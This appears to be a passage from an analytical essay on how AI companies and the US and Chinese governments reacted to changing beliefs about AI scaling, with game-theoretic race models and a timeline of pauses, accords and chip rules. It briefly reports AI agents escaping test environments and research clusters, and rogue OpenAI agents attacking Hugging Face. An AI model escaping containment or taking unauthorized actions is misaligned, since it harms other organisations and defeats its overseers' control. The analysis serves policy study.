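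Incidents and confidence in scaling are hard to separate because the same improvement can cause both. An agent that can work on a difficult problem for days is more valuable, and it is also better at finding a way out of its test environment. Still, the two did not always change together, so sorting the record by each gives some idea of which mattered more.

| | Before the Hugging Face attack | After it |
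|---|---|---|
| Public doubt about scaling | Late 2024 and August 2025: spending rises and no leading company announces a pause | No case |
| Growing confidence | Early 2026: Anthropic drops its general promise to pause | August–November 2026: pauses, a shelved model and a training delay |

Confidence in a high ceiling was evidently not enough by itself to make companies cautious. In January Amodei expected extraordinary progress, yet in February his company, Anthropic, loosened its commitments. Evidence of dangerous ability had made Anthropic more careful about releases even before the July attack. In June it launched a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, and an executive described the company as "deliberately more conservative". It also called for a global pause that month. But OpenAI began pausing training only after an accident. None of these cases combines a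 serious incident with a plateau. Such a case would be the most informative, since it would show whether visible danger is enough to make companies more cautious without faster progress.

Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic also suggests that danger mattered. Their loss curves show similar trends, so their researchers probably had similar grounds for expecting a high ceiling. In August, OpenAI paused and Anthropic said it didn't need to. OpenAI had caused the worst incident, whereas Anthropic had found three cases of unauthorized access in more than 141,000 test runs, which it blamed on a faulty network configuration. OpenAI also had Astra close to its highest danger threshold. With only two companies, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the incidents and how much from Astra.

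Even the incident had several effects at once. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action in the Senate in August, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump. Two lawsuits were filed too late to explain what OpenAI did in August and September, although its lawyers may well have expected them. On 12 November several nonprofits sued five AI companies to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. Four days later California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI*.

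The timing also fits Amodei's explanation of why he had rejected earlier calls for a pause. When an open letter proposed one in 2023, he thought companies would have had nothing useful to do with the time, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he considered current models a "gold mine of insight". In this view, better models made a slowdown both more useful and more urgent, so he could change his mind about pacing even if he still expected the same capability ceiling.

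Tan had predicted that a limited disaster would hardly slow the race unless it led to new rules. OpenAI did respond by stopping two sets of training runs without any new law, but much of the danger it was dealing with fell on OpenAI itself. Agents that escape from a research cluster can damage the company's own systems, and an attack on another firm brings lawsuits and resignations. Anthropic's main reason for its delay was also partly self-interested, because stolen model weights would help its competitors. A company has reason to fix problems like these even if no rival does the same. It has much less reason to accept a long delay to prevent a catastrophe that would harm everyone, and both companies have asked for others to act with them on this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for pacing that combines "collective action among frontier labs with government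 interventions", and two of Amodei's three steps in September depended on other companies or governments.

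## What governments did as beliefs about scaling changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both want governments to help slow AI development. How a government responds depends partly on whether it thinks it is in a *frontier race*, where states compete to build the most capable AI first, or an *adoption race*, where they compete to spread AI through their economies and armed forces. A lead at the frontier matters less once capability stops rising, because rivals can catch up.

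### Two races

Suppose a country's gain from AI is the value of the work its best models could do, multiplied by the share of that work people use them for. Country A's best models are six months ahead of Country B's, but A uses AI for only 20% of suitable work, while B uses it for 40%. If capability levels off, B's models match A's within six months, and B then gains twice as much from AI. If capability doubles every year, A's models are 1.4 times as capable as B's, and B still gains more. A gains more only if capability more than quadruples each year.

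Some AI systems might be decisive without being widely adopted. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives as examples a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure and a method of locating its nuclear submarines. In the extreme case, which the paper calls a "strategic monopoly", one state could dominate all the others even if few of its firms used AI.

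The two beliefs imply different policies.

| Policy | If capability levels off | If capability keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Limit how widely a rival can use AI, but lose sales and influence | Slow a rival's training runs and protect a lead |
| Subsidies | Help firms, schools and the armed forces adopt AI | Build the largest data centres and fund frontier research |
| Safety rules | Regulate particular uses, as for other products | Check models during training and before release |
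| Talks with rivals | Agree on trade, standards and misuse | Agree on speed limits, inspections and incident reports |

Chip controls can make sense whether or not a government expects scaling to keep improving AI, because companies use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. A government that restricts chip exports may therefore be trying to stay ahead in developing more capable AI or in deploying it widely.

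### Would the winner dominate?

The case for a frontier race depends on the prospect of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one state to dominate the rest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind it: AGI is feasible soon, it would give such an advantage to whoever controlled it alone, a country's security depends on who controls it, and some rival is racing or probably will. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing in 2024. He added that a healthy lead would give the United States time to spend on safety (recounted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

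This argument holds only if the ceiling is high and capability rises so steeply that a lead of a few months becomes a gap rivals can't close.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if the racers' assumptions are true, racing is self-defeating. If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Capability would also have to rise so fast that researchers had little time to learn how to control the system. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own democracy. Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem, because rivals would keep up if spies could steal the research and would have more reason to attack if they couldn't.

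In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each of two states gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. This is a coordination game, and a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same.

A government that fears superintelligence could still race to build it. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. An agreement with inspections would have to cut the 20% to below 10% to make holding back the safer choice. Doubt about whether AI can reach superintelligence wouldn't change the decision, because it reduces both risks in the same proportion.

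Katzke and Futerman say much less about an intermediate ceiling, at which AI could give the leader a large economic and military advantage without threatening anyone's nuclear deterrent. Rivals would then have less reason to attack, and researchers would have more time to make the systems safe. Racing could still be harmful, but the assumptions behind it would no longer imply that it is self-defeating. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from an effort to keep a general technological lead over China, which they describe as the dominant aim in American politics at the time.

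Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any developer would get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. An AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15, but perhaps not rivals at level 29. They argue that leads will probably be small because larger training runs bring diminishing returns, and because followers can train their models on a leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and stopping the best-resourced state hackers requires level five.

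OpenAI's faster gains in pretraining since early 2026 weaken the argument from diminishing returns. But the leading American companies are still rarely more than a few months apart, so faster progress has not yet put one of them far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that self-improving AI systems could create a much larger gap. They reply that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case no state would have the advantage.

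Their payoff table supports restraint less strongly than their conclusion does. After they adjust it for these arguments, a country gets 3 whether or not it races against a rival that holds back. Against a rival that races, it gets 1 if it races and 0 if it holds back. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore do better to race. The case for restraint depends on their claim that one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. If a rival would hold back 20% of the time against a racing country, restraint would have to raise that chance to more than 47% to be worthwhile.

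Hendrycks and colleagues expect threats to restrain states where trust can't. Under *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, a state that tried to monopolise superintelligence would face sabotage by its rivals, from covert interference with training runs to missile strikes on data centres. They think the AI superpowers are already in this position. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

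This plan assumes a high ceiling that states can reach only through large, visible projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that better algorithms and chips will eventually reduce the need for huge data centres, so deterrence could delay superintelligence but not prevent it. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which strengthens that objection.

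Deterrence also requires rivals to have similar beliefs about the ceiling. Suppose a state would lose 100 from a rival's monopoly if the ceiling is high, and would lose 30 from retaliation if it launched a strike that prevented the monopoly. It would strike if it put the probability of a high ceiling, q, above 0.3. A rival with a q of 0.1 might see its own data centre as an ordinary business investment and not expect the attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would start a war over activity that looked harmless, though they think it might if it could see that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself.

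The rest of the strategy depends less on how capable AI can become. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, make more chips at home and adopt AI in their armed forces, all of which could be worthwhile even if AI progress plateaued.

### The United States

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Reports that pretraining gains were slowing appeared the same month. The commission evidently believed that AGI was within reach and that being first mattered, but it could only advise. In December, Katzke and Futerman wrote that the idea had so far had little influence on military or industrial policy.

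President Trump's administration described AI development as a race. In January 2025, Trump ordered officials to end measures the previous administration had adopted to regulate advanced AI. The AI Action Plan, released that July, said the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Trump wrote in the plan that breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power, spark entirely new industries", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

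Those words suggest that officials expected a lot from AI, but not necessarily superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a finish line, which is why nobody speaks of a "GDP race", and that dominance in AI could mean market share as easily as a decisive military lead. The three orders issued with the plan covered both kinds of race. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, one sped up the building of data centres, another promoted exports of complete American AI systems, and the third required federal agencies to buy ideologically neutral language models. The export programme looks most like an attempt to win the adoption race abroad.

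Parts of the plan also had support from both parties before Trump took office. According to a background paper from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026), many recommendations in an earlier congressional report matched the plan, including more computing power for researchers, AI education in schools and better testing. These measures would be useful whether the ceiling on AI capabilities was high or low.

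Officials stated their beliefs more directly after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Fortune (2025) reports that he called the situation "Goldilocks". His evidence, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), was that the leading models had similar scores and companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible if one of them had begun a rapid take-off. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

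Sacks had reason to doubt that one company was about to move far ahead of the others. But rivals can stay close while all improving quickly, so their closeness is weak evidence about the ceiling, and he accepted that models were still improving strongly. Krishnan's conclusion was much less justified, since GPT-5's capability score was almost exactly on trend. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* warned that policymakers would come to believe progress was slowing and see less urgency in preparing for transformative AI.

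A later decision fits that worry. In December 2025, the administration said it would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues cite this as evidence that the United States was not consistently racing. But it is weak evidence about officials' view of the ceiling, as an invented example shows. Suppose selling chips gains a country 5 in revenue and influence, but strengthens its rival, which does the country 20 in harm if the ceiling is high and 2 if it is low. The country should sell only if q, the probability it gives to a high ceiling, is below about 0.17. If the rival could replace half of those chips with its own, the harm would halve, and the country should sell if q is below about 0.44. Two governments with very different views of the ceiling could therefore make the same decision.

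In June 2026 Trump signed an order for the government to review powerful models before their release, which revived the reasoning behind a policy he had abolished 17 months earlier. A draft had allowed 90 days for the review. PPC Land reports that he delayed signing after objections from industry, including from Sacks, and that the final version allowed 30. The cut seems to have more to do with lobbying than with new evidence about AI. The order also included a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, so hacking was probably a larger concern than superintelligence.

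Trump still described AI as a race that September, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" On 29 September, he and industry leaders announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It provides for checks by outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards as part of "four layers of controls and auditing". Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Gan notes that it has no penalties and doesn't address how fast companies develop AI.

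The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage and promised not to "stifle" the technology. He also backed more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The new name is weak evidence of belief, because renaming takes little effort. If it did reflect a real belief, it suggests an expectation of a high ceiling and limited concern about danger, a combination that favours racing in the model of Abraham and colleagues.

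Basu points out that the accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations". A government unsure about the ceiling might reasonably start with a light agreement and keep the option of stricter rules. That option is less useful if dangerous systems could arrive before Congress passes a law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

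In Gan's model, companies would also slow down if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, and each would bear all of the danger that its own research added, so they would move at the pace they would choose together. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private. Publishing would also give their findings to foreign rivals, so a government in a frontier race has a reason to oppose openness, even though it could slow the race at home.

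The US government tightened access to chips on 19 November. Its new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that one of them, Moonshot, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. A delay that long would matter a great deal in a frontier race, but a government might also close this loophole in existing controls for ordinary security reasons.

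### China

China's best-known AI policy is about adoption. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the AI Plus plan in August 2025. It sets targets of more than 70% penetration for AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and it covers industry, science, consumption, public services and government. China's premier had announced the AI Plus initiative in March 2024, so the plan wasn't a reaction to disappointment with GPT-5, which came out the same month as the plan.

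We would expect an adoption plan like AI Plus from a government that thinks capability will level off or that followers can catch up cheaply, but also from one whose companies can't buy enough advanced chips to lead at the frontier. The plan therefore doesn't show whether Chinese leaders doubt that superintelligence is possible or just doubt that China can build it first.

Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors may believe it, but the technology industry also benefits when governments fear falling behind. Rendall and colleagues add that American talk of a race could lead China to start one.

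Part of their evidence is that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China took a step in that direction on 16 October 2026, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas but still let foreigners use them through websites and apps. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

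China probably does not expect the next model to decide the balance of power, since its controls exempt published models and it has promised easier licences for new ones. It seems to want foreigners to adopt its technology while it keeps some control over the most valuable parts. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls could also give China something to trade for American chips.

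The clearest Chinese statement of belief in a high capability ceiling appeared in November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

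The essay is better evidence than a remark by one researcher because of the journal's standing, but it doesn't commit the government to anything. A country that is behind also has a reason to stress shared danger, because a slowdown would limit the leader more. China's leaders may still be sincere. If so, they believe in both a high capability ceiling and a serious danger, the combination that makes a mutual pause most attractive in Katzke and Futerman's model.

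### Talks between the two governments

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

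These talks don't limit how fast either side develops AI, unlike the moratorium in Roussel and colleagues' model. Human involvement in military decisions is desirable even if AI never improves again, so agreeing to it reveals little about how high governments think the ceiling is. The incident channel is more useful if the ceiling is high, because it could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

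Friendly statements alone can't establish much trust. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, a state that has decided to race gets a payoff of 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival races. It therefore wants its rival to hold back, which gives it a reason to promise restraint even though it plans to race. Agreeing to inspections would be better evidence, since a state that planned to race would be reluctant to accept them.

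Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks doubtful now, because companies train frontier models and serve customers with the same kinds of chips. During OpenAI's September pause, its paid services kept running. An inspector would have to learn what the chips were doing, which could reveal commercial and military secrets.

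### Beliefs and other motives

The record doesn't show that beliefs about scaling drove American policy. If they had, the government should have raced less when confidence fell and more when it rose. The call for a Manhattan-style project came just as people began to doubt pretraining, and the Action Plan came between DeepSeek's success and GPT-5's disappointing launch. The government then agreed to the sale of better chips to China a month after new coding models had restored confidence in AI progress.

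Policy became somewhat more cautious in 2026, but evidence of danger was growing along with confidence in scaling. The accord followed OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and two company pauses, so it can't be credited to a higher estimate of the ceiling alone. The November chip rule fits growing confidence better, though long-standing rivalry with China would also explain it.

The strongest evidence that a government believes in a high ceiling would be a policy that makes little sense otherwise, such as a secret, state-funded project to build superintelligence or an agreement to let a rival inspect its largest training runs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the world was not yet in a race to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies released many frontier models openly. Private companies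 still lead the field, and China's draft controls protect open releases. Both governments talk about superintelligence far more than they did in 2024, but most of what they have done would also make sense for a country that expected AI to become an important but ordinary technology.
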